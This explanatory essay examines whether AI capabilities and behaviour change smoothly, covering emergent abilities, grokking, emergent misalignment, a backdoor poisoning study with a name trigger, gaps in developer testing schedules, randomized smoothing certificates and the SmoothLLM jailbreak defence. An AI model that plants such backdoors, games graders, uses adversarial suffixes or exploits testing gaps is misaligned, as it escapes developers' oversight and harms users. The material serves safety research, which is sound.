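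A difference of one token can lead to a different outcome. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of the same model on the same programming task, with the model set to always pick the most probable token. The runs were identical for 93 tokens and then diverged, perhaps because tiny rounding differences changed which of two almost equally probable tokens ranked higher. One run found the right place in the code and succeeded, while the other edited the wrong place and failed.

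Rewording a task can have a delayed effect on an agent's behavior. Zhang and Guo (2026), in *AgentDiff*, gave agents built on ten models about 11,150 variants of 1,530 questions. Paraphrases and synonyms changed the final answer 19.69 percentage points more often than reordering, reformatting or distracting text did. The agents usually took the same first action as they did on the original question, and their reasoning began to differ from the second step onwards. Checking only the first action would therefore miss most of the effect.

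This seems to conflict with *Brittlebench*, where paraphrases were usually the mildest change. But *Brittlebench* measured accuracy on single questions, while Zhang and Guo counted changed answers after several steps. A small shift that leaves one multiple-choice answer intact has more chances to change the answer in a longer task.

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) estimates that each step an agent takes off the standard solution path raises the probability that its next step is also off the path by 22.7 percentage points, for example from 10% to about 33%. However, an agent can still reach the same result by a different path, and repeated runs can follow the same path to a wrong result. For this reason, *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026), which proposes a way to measure how far repeated runs drift apart, treats consistency and correctness as independent.

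Smoothness could still give a useful guarantee for agents if it applied to the probabilities of actions rather than to single runs. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, a small change to the prompt alters the probability of any set of next actions by at most ε. After T steps, the probability of any final outcome then differs by at most Tε. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, the agent's chance of causing an accident could rise by at most 10 percentage points. With ε = 0.01 over the same 100 steps, the limit is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. The bound ε would also have to be proven for the entire model on every possible history. Such a proof is probably a long way off, since the bounds for much smaller transformers are already loose.

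## Sudden changes during training and with scale

Further training invalidates a robustness certificate, although one can sometimes repair it after a very small update. Suppose retraining changes only the last layer, by a matrix with a spectral norm of 0.01, and the input to that layer has a Euclidean norm of 10. The scores then move by at most 0.1 in Euclidean distance, which shrinks the margin by at most about 0.14. But a new model usually starts from fresh random weights and often has a different size, so it has no layers that correspond to the old ones for this comparison.

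Developers have no certificates for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. They test a model, train it further or build a bigger one, and test again. To treat the models in between as safe, they must assume that abilities change gradually with training and size. This is an assumed bound, since nobody can inspect the weights of a model that hasn't been trained yet.

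### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, on a set of short arithmetic problems, accuracy was close to zero for versions of the language model GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters, then rose sharply at that size.

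Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had produced many of these jumps. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules that give no credit for nearly right answers. One requires the answer to match the correct text exactly, and the other requires the model to rank the right option first.

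A task with ten steps shows the effect. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, all ten succeed with probability p¹⁰.

| Reliability of each step | Average number of correct steps | All ten correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

If a task has ten independent steps and a model's reliability on each rises from 90% to 99%, the average number of correct steps rises by less than one, but the chance of getting all ten right rises from 35% to 90%. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic. Performance improved gradually with model size when they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, instead of marking it right or wrong. They also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

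Wei and colleagues had already pointed out that exact matching can hide gradual progress, but they thought this didn't fully explain the jumps, because some classification tasks also showed them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) supports their view. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their training loss fell below a certain level, even under continuous scoring. So the scoring rule explains many of the jumps, but probably not all.

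### When harm needs every step

Giving partial credit makes the curve smoother, but the harm itself may be all-or-nothing. If a cyberattack needs ten steps in a row, getting nine right doesn't cause nine tenths of the damage. The risk of such an attack is better measured by the right-hand column of the table, which does rise quickly.

The reply is still useful because it suggests measuring the reliability of each step and calculating the chance of completing the whole task from that. If the error rate per step, e, is small, the chance of completing all k steps is about exp(−ke), so halving e replaces a success rate s with √s. Starting from a success rate of 1%, successive halvings of e raise it to about 10%, 32%, 56% and 75%.

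One halving can raise the success rate by at most 25 percentage points (from 25% to 50%), however long the task is, which is a smoothness bound. But a developer also needs to know how many halvings will happen before the next test. Three halvings can raise a success rate of 1% to 56%, and a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 61% chance of failing all of 50 test attempts.

The calculation assumes independent errors, so agents that notice and correct their own mistakes do better than it predicts. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If the attacker's model completes the ten steps 35% of the time, and failures don't alert the victim or use up something scarce, the probability of at least one success in ten tries is about 99%. Harm can then become likely well before a single attempt is reliable.

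All of this also takes for granted that the reliability of each step improves gradually.

### Grokking

There is good evidence that some networks change abruptly during training. In the best-known case, reported in 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic with remainders, such as division modulo 97. In one run, the network solved almost all of its training problems within 1,000 steps but took close to a million steps to do equally well on problems it had not seen. The researchers called this delayed jump "grokking".

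In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues studied one such network, a one-layer transformer they trained to add numbers modulo 113. They found that it had learned to convert each number into sine and cosine waves and combine these using trigonometric identities. They could then measure how well the network did using only those waves, and how well it did without them.

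The network memorized answers for about the first 1,400 passes through the training data. It then built up the wave method until about pass 9,400, but still performed poorly on new problems. Over the next 4,600 passes it discarded the memorized answers, and its errors on new problems fell sharply. The internal measures had been changing gradually long before this drop.

A smoother quantity therefore underlay the jump, but the researchers found it by reverse-engineering a network that had already learned the task. They could not have used it to warn of an ability whose mechanism nobody knew. The networks were also tiny and saw the same few thousand problems thousands of times, unlike a large language model in training.

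Language models have at least one comparable transition. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that, during a short period early in training, models with more than one layer develop attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. In the same period, the models become sharply better at using earlier parts of the text, and the overall training loss curve has a bump. Researchers have not found such a bump for most other abilities, so a smooth loss curve is weak evidence that nothing has changed abruptly.

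### Runs that differ only in the random seed

A random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Two training runs that differ only in their seed can produce models that perform almost identically on one test and very differently on another.

In 2020, Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset.) All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences, but their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor".

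Variation between random seeds is another possible explanation for emergent abilities. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers many times, with different seeds, on tasks that tested them on longer sequences than they had seen in training. At some model sizes, the runs fell into two distinct groups, one that had learned the task and one that had not. The share of runs that learned the task rose gradually with model size, but a plot of a single run at each size could show a sudden jump.

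For instance, if 20% of runs learn a task at one model size and 60% do at the next, a researcher who trains one model of each size has a 48% chance of seeing the ability appear and an 8% chance of seeing it disappear. The probability of learning the task is smooth here, as the probabilities of an agent's actions might be, but a developer releases a single model, not an average. Training a frontier model dozens of times would cost far too much, so developers seldom know how different the result could have been.

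### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the new data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. In some of these answers, the fine-tuned model claimed that AI should enslave humans.

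In a control experiment, the users said they needed insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code was equally insecure, but the model showed almost no misalignment. Changing the stated reason for the requests across the dataset, which a check of the code alone would have missed, therefore determined whether the model learned only to write insecure code or became broadly misaligned.

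In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner and colleagues studied how this kind of misalignment develops during training. They produced misaligned models with as few as half a billion parameters by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice on extreme sports. In one experiment, they fine-tuned only a very small addition to a single layer so they could track the direction in which it pushed the model's internal states. That direction turned sharply within a short stretch of training. When they amplified the addition, misaligned answers also increased abruptly around the same steps.

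Behaviour at normal strength could change more gradually than the amplified version suggests. Still, 6,000 examples are a tiny fraction of a large model's training data. If the distance between two training sets is the share of records in which they differ, these results rule out any small Lipschitz bound on behaviour.

### Clean data that strengthens a poison

One way to check a suspicious batch of training data is to fine-tune a model on that batch alone and look for bad behaviour. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a batch can pass this test and still create a backdoor when mixed with harmless data.

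Researchers instructed one copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing German, for a user called Michael. Earlier research had found that a model can pick up such traits from unrelated data if it started from the same weights as the model that wrote the data, but a student model fine-tuned on these 5,000 lists never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the student answered 72.0% of prompts mentioning Michael in German, and none of the other prompts.

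Extra training doesn't explain the result. Repeating the poisoned lists for the same number of steps produced no German, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists without any clean ones raised the rate to at most 4.0%. Removing the names from the prompts eliminated the effect in all nine settings.

The researchers also kept the training set at 30,000 examples and varied the share that was poisoned. The German rate for Michael was 0% with no poison, 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned, and 0% when all of it was. A developer who tested only the fully clean and fully poisoned datasets would have found no sign of the problem.

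A smoothness bound would help here, but only with more tests. The rate rose by 58.7 points while the poisoned share rose by 30, so the rate's Lipschitz constant is at least about 2. Even if 2 were known to be a valid bound, a developer who found a rate of 0% in every test would have to test 11 mixtures instead of two, spaced 10 percentage points apart, to guarantee a rate of at most 10% in between.

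Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model of what happens. The student can attribute the trait to the task (continuing lists of numbers) or to the trigger (the name Michael). Let u and v be the amounts it attributes to each. With n_p poisoned examples and n_c clean ones of the same kind, training minimizes

n_p(1 − u − v)² + (a + n_c)u² + cv²,

where a and c represent the resistance to changing the original model's response to the task and to the trigger. The task is a much more prominent feature than a single name, so a is much smaller than c.

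1. The first term is small only if u and v add up to nearly 1, since every poisoned example contains both the task and the trigger.
2. Without clean data, it is cheaper to increase u. The student attributes the trait to the number task, which never comes up in ordinary conversation, so the trait stays hidden.
3. Each clean example shows the task without the trait, which makes u more expensive and pushes the explanation towards v.
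4. Solving for the minimum gives v = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c)).

With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, v is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 when 100,000 clean examples are added. The formula also reproduces the rise and fall at a fixed dataset size. It doesn't explain why another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the trait without clean data once it had 50,000 or more poisoned examples.

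Misalignment showed a smaller version of the effect. The poisoned examples were answers that exploited the grading rule instead of doing the task properly, under an instruction that explicitly asked for this. Such an instruction, called an inoculation prompt, is meant to keep the behaviour from spreading to other situations. With training on 970 of these examples, the share of misaligned answers under the same instruction went from 4.3% to 6.7%. When only 20% of the 970 examples were poisoned and the rest were the model's own normal answers, the share was 15.7% under that instruction and 4.5% under an ordinary prompt. The rates after training began are the highest reached during each run, so the final model could be less misaligned.

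A small network for recognizing handwritten digits behaved in the same way, so the effect isn't peculiar to language models. Clarke and colleagues added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them as 7. The network then mistook 9.8% of patched images of other digits for 7s. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%.

These experiments are evidence against the assumption that each part of a dataset has its own effect and can be tested separately. They don't show that adding one record can change a model abruptly. The rate of German answers rose fairly steadily as the researchers added thousands of clean examples. The evidence comes from deliberately constructed data and mostly from two small language models, and the researchers have not tested the effect in pretraining. When they trained all of Gemma's weights instead of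 a small add-on, the German answers usually appeared and then vanished in later passes through the data. This matters for periodic tests, because a test at the end of training would have missed those answers.

### Smooth averages

Averages over many tasks look much more regular. A widely used measure is the time horizon, which the evaluation organization METR defines as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. According to Newsroom Test's *AI is already building AI* (2026), a June newsletter summarizing data from Anthropic, the time horizon had been doubling every four months and had reached 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic has since released more capable models.

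A steady trend of this kind still allows fast changes on a particular task. If we assume for simplicity that an agent is equally likely to fail in each hour of work, doubling its time horizon halves its hourly error rate, and the square-root rule applies again. On a task that takes a person 40 hours, the success rate would be about 1% with a horizon of 6 hours, 10% with 12, 31% with 24 and 56% with 48. At one doubling every four months, the rate would rise from 1% to 56% in a year, and a developer who tested the task only at the start and end of that year would see a single jump.

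Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's own capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that the company attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. A few weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His claim is in tension with the report's finding, but both could be true, for example if AI assistance has kept research from slowing down.

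An index can also hide a jump in one of its parts. If it averages 100 abilities and one of them goes from complete failure to complete success, the index rises by only one point. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe rapid change on one task, the strategy video game *Slay the Spire*. The game was hard for the leading models at first, but half a year later they won more than nine runs in ten at its base difficulty. Yet Epoch, the research organization that published the newsletter, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work and concluded that they could not yet automate that work.

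Smooth averages are good evidence against a sudden jump in all of a model's capabilities at once, but much weaker evidence about whether it has just gained one dangerous capability.

### Testing intervals and safety buffers

The leading developers' first safety frameworks made the smoothness assumption fairly explicit. They set testing intervals in terms of effective compute, which counts algorithmic improvements as well as the amount of computation.

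| Framework | Test after this growth in effective compute | Other interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times | Every 3 months |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2 times | Major algorithmic breakthroughs |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times | Every 3 months of fine-tuning progress |

Anthropic combined its testing interval with a safety buffer. The tests were supposed to trigger a response while a model would still need at least 6 times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous ability. A model that had just passed would be tested again at 4 times its current effective compute, before it could reach 6 times.

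Whether a factor of 6 is enough depends on how quickly errors fall as effective compute grows. If a model completes a long task 1% of the time, and its error rate per step is inversely proportional to effective compute, then 6 times the compute raises its success rate to 46%. If the error rate instead halves only with each fourfold increase in compute, the success rate reaches 15%. Neither case would leave a comfortable buffer if even occasional success were dangerous. None of the frameworks derives its factor from a measured rate of this kind.

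Tests scheduled by compute can also miss changes caused by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the 6,000 examples in the insecure-code experiment took negligible compute, so no interval based on compute alone would have triggered a new test. The three-month rules partly address this, but a calendar interval covers more progress when research speeds up. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) cites a METR estimate that AI research inside Anthropic is going about 1.9 times as fast as it otherwise would, and possibly up to 3 times. Three months would then contain nearly six months of progress at the old pace, or nine at the upper figure. Code output is a less reliable measure of the speed-up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers write 8 times as much code as before, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

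The developers have since moved away from fixed compute intervals as their main safeguard:

- **Anthropic** widened its interval for fine-tuning and similar improvements to six months in 2024 while keeping the fourfold rule. Version 3 of its policy, from February 2026, relies on risk reports every three to six months.
- **OpenAI** revised its framework in April 2025 to use frequent automated tests, followed by deeper investigations by experts. It has also applied stronger safeguards before it had definitive evidence that a model needed them, as it did for biology with ChatGPT agent in July 2025.
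- **Google DeepMind** uses alert thresholds, which are test results set below the level it considers dangerous. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) dates the third version of the framework to September 2025 and lists four risk areas: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation.

Testing more often shortens the interval in which an ability can change unnoticed. Alert thresholds and early safeguards leave a margin for larger changes. Both approaches are sensible, but neither gives a numerical bound on how much an ability can grow before the next test.

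Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 are a recent example. Teams of experts used the model on difficult biology problems, and graders estimated that reproducing their work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its second biology threshold, and Mowshowitz agreed.

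He expects some future model to make a step change once somebody finds a way around the weaknesses that now limit these models, and wrote, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance." He also asked how high a result would have crossed the threshold. Without an answer, outsiders cannot tell how much buffer is left.

One strength of the method is that its tests use graded scores as well as pass or fail, as the reply to Wei and colleagues would recommend. The estimate of working days nearly doubled between the two models, so the tests can detect progress well before a team produces a feasible plan. But graded scores give less warning when a single weakness causes most of the failures. For example, a model with a 95% chance of getting each of nine steps right and a 5% chance on the tenth would complete a ten-step task about 3% of the time. If a new tool or better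 prompting raised its chance on the tenth step to 95%, its success rate would rise to about 60% without further training.

Anthropic's own assessment describes weaknesses that could be this kind of bottleneck, since the model still misjudges which ideas are new and which technical details matter. Testers could check for one directly by having an expert do the weak step and measuring how well the model does the rest. A high score with that help would be a warning, even if the model nearly always failed on its own.

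## Making an arbitrary model smooth by adding noise

Developers can impose a bound on how a finished model responds to changes in its input, even though they cannot yet bound how much further training will change its abilities. Randomized smoothing imposes such a bound without using the model's weights. It adds different random noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each copy, and returns the most common answer. The original model, called the base model, can be arbitrarily steep or even discontinuous. It only has to be measurable, meaning that each answer has a well-defined probability under the noise, and every classifier in practical use meets this condition.

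### Why averaging limits the rate of change

Suppose a base model takes a single number as input and answers "cat" below 0 and "dog" from 0 upwards, so its answer jumps at 0. If we add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 to the input, half of the noisy copies give "dog" at x = 0, and about 58% do at x = 0.1. The probability of "dog" now rises smoothly with x, with a slope of at most about 0.8.

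The same limit holds for every base model and any number of dimensions. The noisy copies of an input form a cloud, and moving the input moves the cloud without changing its shape. If σ = 0.5 and the input moves by 0.1, the old and new clouds overlap by about 92%, so the probability of an answer can change by at most about 8 percentage points, whatever the base model does. More noise makes the clouds wider, so they overlap more and the probabilities change more slowly.

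This limit is looser than necessary when one answer is much more probable than the others. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves a tighter limit. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ its density. The inverse Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes about 2.33.

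1. Let p(x) be the probability that the base model gives a certain answer to a noisy copy x + σZ, where Z is standard normal noise. Let h equal 1 where the model gives that answer and 0 elsewhere. The slope of p in a direction u is the average of h(x + σZ) · (u · Z), divided by σ.
2. For a given p, this average is largest if the model gives the answer on exactly the share p of noisy copies that lie furthest in direction u. It then equals φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so the slope of p is at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ.
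3. Converting p to Φ⁻¹(p) divides its slope by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). The slope of Φ⁻¹(p) is therefore at most 1/σ, which makes 1/σ a Lipschitz bound.
4. Let A be the most likely answer, with probability pA, and B its closest rival, with probability pB. Moving the input by r lowers Φ⁻¹(pA) by at most r/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(pB) by at most r/σ. A therefore stays ahead as long as r is less than

R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

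With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 · (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. The simpler overlap argument, with its slope of 0.8, gives only about 0.61.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, had already proved the same radius in a different way. They also proved that pA and pB alone cannot guarantee a larger one. If the base model's boundary is a flat surface, as in the "cat" and "dog" example, a change just longer than R can alter the answer.

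The bound 1/σ is enforced in the sense used earlier, but by the averaging rather than the network's design. If the base model is badly trained, the theorem still holds, but the radius is small or zero.

### Estimating the probabilities

There is no practical way to calculate pA exactly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run the base model on 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most common answer as the candidate.
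2. Run it on 100,000 fresh copies and count how often the candidate appears. Reusing the first 100 would bias the count towards an answer that came first by luck.
3. Calculate a lower limit for pA that holds with 99.9% confidence, and use 1 minus that limit as the upper limit for pB.
4. If the lower limit is above ½, certify the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(lower limit). Otherwise, abstain.

In the example above, if 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit is about 0.989 and the certified radius falls from 1.16 to about 1.14.

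Sampling also limits how large the radius can be. Suppose all 100,000 copies agree. If pA were below 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, the chance of this would be less than 0.1%. The lower limit on pA is therefore 0.99993 and the radius is about 3.8σ, even if the base model gives the same answer to every possible input. The maximum radius is about 3.2σ with 10,000 samples and only about 4.3σ with a million.

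The 0.1% error rate applies to each certificate, so someone who issues 10,000 should expect up to ten to be invalid. A correctly computed Lipschitz certificate has no such error rate.

### The certificate belongs to the smoothed model

The guarantee covers only the smoothed model's answer, which is the majority vote over noisy copies of the image. If a company certifies the smoothed model but saves money by running the base model once per image, a tiny change to the image could still alter the answer users get.

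Even the smoothed model's answer has to be estimated from a sample of noisy copies of the input. A user who doesn't need a radius can take far fewer copies, and the procedure abstains when the vote is too close. In an ImageNet test by Cohen and colleagues with σ = 0.25, prediction took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, and the procedure abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

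An attacker can exploit this within the certified radius by moving an image close to the point where two answers tie. The correct answer still has the highest probability, but the vote is so close that the program abstains. The certificate therefore limits the chance of a different answer but does not guarantee that the program will answer. That may be acceptable for a spam filter, but a car that stops recognizing road signs is unsafe even if it never misreads one.

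### Removing the noise before classifying

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 colour values, so noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves it a Euclidean distance of about 194, while the certified radius is around 1. An ordinary classifier has not been trained on such noisy images and usually fails on them, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with added noise.

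*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead puts a denoising network in front of an existing classifier. The same proof applies, because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base model. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, noticed that diffusion models are already trained to remove this kind of noise. They combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier, without training either.

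A diffusion model normally generates an image in hundreds of small steps, but they cleaned each copy in just one. This is much faster, and classifiers were more accurate on the cleaned copies. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) likewise finds that extra steps add randomness and lower accuracy on unaltered images.

A denoised image equals the original plus σ times the error in the estimated noise, so the classifier receives slightly wrong images, and the errors grow with σ. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, search for the noise that does the most damage after denoising and train the classifier on the resulting images. A bad denoiser makes the certified radius smaller, but the certificate stays valid because the theorem allows any base model.

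### ImageNet results and their cost

The table gives certified robust accuracy on ImageNet. The clean accuracy is for the model that each group used at a radius of 1.

| Method | Clean | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 57% | 49% | 37% |
| Public denoiser and classifier (Carlini and colleagues) | 77.1% | 71.1% | 54.3% |
| Classifier trained on denoiser errors (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 79% | 74% | 64% |
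| LipNeXt, deterministic (Hu and colleagues) | 41.0% | not reported | 22.4% |

The figures from Hedayatnia and colleagues are the highest here, but they come from only 100 images. A classifier with ordinary fine-tuning certified 59% at a radius of 1 in the same test, so the improvement is five images. Carlini and colleagues used 1,000 images, so their 54.3% is more reliable.

At a radius of 1, smoothing certifies more than twice as many images as the best deterministic network. Part of this gap arises because the public classifier was trained on extra data, while LipNeXt was trained on ImageNet alone. But smoothing also has the inherent advantage that it works with any network, including designs with no useful Lipschitz bound.

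Smoothing takes far more computation than LipNeXt, which needs one pass through the network for each certificate. Cohen and colleagues needed 100,000 passes, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image on a graphics card released in 2018. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 passes through a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million. They report a latency of 1.5 seconds at a batch size of 32. If that is the time for a whole batch, one certificate takes about eight minutes. Brau and colleagues regard the amount of computation and the fact that the guarantee is only probabilistic as the two main obstacles to using smoothing.

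*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports nearly ten times faster certification. Instead of relying on sampling alone, it calculates how noise passes through a locally linear approximation of the network. This approximation can differ from the real network, a problem ordinary smoothing avoids. If the certificate doesn't account for that error, the certified radius can be too large.

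### Choosing how much noise to add

Noise destroys both adversarial changes and image detail. The classifier that Carlini and colleagues tested labeled 88.6% of ImageNet images correctly without smoothing. With smoothing, its accuracy fell to 82.8% at σ = 0.25, 77.1% at σ = 0.5 and 60.0% at σ = 1.

Less noise preserves more of the image's detail but lowers the maximum radius that can be certified. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 samples per image. With σ = 0.25, a public denoiser and classifier certified 57.0% of images at a radius of 0.5 but none at a radius of 1, which is above the maximum of 3.2σ, or 0.8. With σ = 1, the same networks certified 32.2% at 0.5 and 19.3% at 1.

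The best σ differs between images, but simply choosing it separately for each image would break the proof, because a small change to the image could switch the noise level and make the smoothed model's probabilities jump. Sun and colleagues use a smoothed network to choose the noise level as well, and certify that its choice stays the same within some radius. The final certified radius is the smaller of the radii for the noise level and the answer, and the two error rates add up. Their proofs are also formalized in Lean.

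On ImageNet, the fine-tuned system certified 60.6% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 48.0% at a radius of 1, beating the previous method for choosing noise per image. But a fixed σ of 0.5 without fine-tuning did better there, certifying 64.4% and 52.4%. The fine-tuned system covers a wider range of radii, and still certified 17.0% at a radius of 2, where the fixed σ certified none. On CIFAR-10, it raised the time per certificate from about 14 to 23 seconds.

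### Why small changes to every pixel are harder

Gaussian noise gives a guarantee in Euclidean distance, but many attacks instead limit the largest change to any single value. Changing each of an image's d values by e moves the image a Euclidean distance of e√d, so a guarantee with Euclidean radius R covers such changes only up to R/√d per value, as *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) notes.

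For an ImageNet picture, √d is about 388, so covering a change of 8 levels out of 255 in every value would require a Euclidean radius of about 12.2. With 100,000 samples, the radius can be at most 3.8σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.2. That is more than three times the difference between black and white, and noise that strong would erase all detail.

CIFAR-10 images are smaller, so guarding against the same attack requires a radius of only about 1.74. The fine-tuned system by Sun and colleagues certified 8.8% of images at 1.75. Adversarially trained networks classify about 75% of images correctly under the strongest known attacks of this size, though without a proof.

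Three groups showed in 2020 that a different kind of noise would not solve the problem:

- Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that the largest certifiable radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for a wide class of noise distributions that treat every pixel independently. Within one broad family, Gaussian noise is as good as any other up to a constant factor.
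- Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, asked how much noise a given radius requires if the method must work for every base model. For 99% of the pixels, the standard deviation has to grow at least in proportion to √d, so the noise eventually swamps the image.
- Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, ruled out useful accuracy beyond a radius of order 1/√d for any method that uses only the probabilities of the labels under noise. Their result holds even if the noise differs from one input to the next.

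Higher resolution partly offsets this. As Cohen and colleagues note, a 224 by 224 image stays recognizable under noise that makes a 56 by 56 one unrecognizable, because neighbouring pixels show nearly the same thing and their noise averages out. Users can therefore raise σ as resolution increases.

The theorem about label probabilities also does not rule out methods that collect more information about the base model. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* mentions one, double sampling, which also measures the label probabilities under a second noise distribution. The problem is specific to distances of this kind. If distance is the sum of all the changes, uniform noise works well. The 2020 paper by Yang, Duan and colleagues reports using it to certify 55% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1.

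### Noise for text

Gaussian noise can't be added to words directly, so *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) adds it to the vectors inside a text classifier and also hides some of the words. The resulting radius is a distance between vectors, so it protects against replacing a word only if the two words' vectors are close enough. The paper's appendix gives the Lipschitz bound of Φ⁻¹(p) as σ, when it should be 1/σ. With σ = 0.5, using the printed value would make the certified radius four times too large.

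Deleting words at random gives a guarantee about the text itself. Suppose the program deletes each word with probability 0.9. If an attacker replaces one word, 90% of the copies are unaffected because that word was deleted, so no answer's probability can change by more than 0.1. If the attacker replaces two, at least 81% are unaffected and the limit is 0.19. An answer with a probability of 0.75 therefore keeps its majority after any two replacements, but perhaps not after three. As with images, this holds for every base model. Edit-distance certificates can use the same argument. However, the classifier sees only about a tenth of the words, which may be enough to recognize a sports article but not to check a contract.

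Two long chatbot answers are almost never identical, so a majority vote on the exact text is meaningless. Smoothing can only certify a simpler property, such as whether the answer is harmful. Running a large model 10,000 times for every prompt would also take too much compute to be practical.

### SmoothLLM and its assumption

Alexander Robey and colleagues proposed SmoothLLM in 2023 as a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful answers it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks add a string of apparently meaningless characters to the end of a harmful request. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes a fraction of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. A separate check classifies each answer as harmful or harmless, and SmoothLLM returns one of the answers from the larger group.

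SmoothLLM's guarantee, unlike Gaussian smoothing's, requires the attack string to be "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails whenever at least k of its characters change. Suppose a prompt has 200 characters, the last 100 are the attack string, and SmoothLLM changes 20 characters at random. On average, ten of the changes fall in the attack string. If k = 5, more than 99% of the copies defeat the attack, and the majority vote is almost certainly safe. If k = 15, the assumption guarantees that only about 2% of the copies defeat the attack, so there is almost no guarantee that the majority vote is safe.

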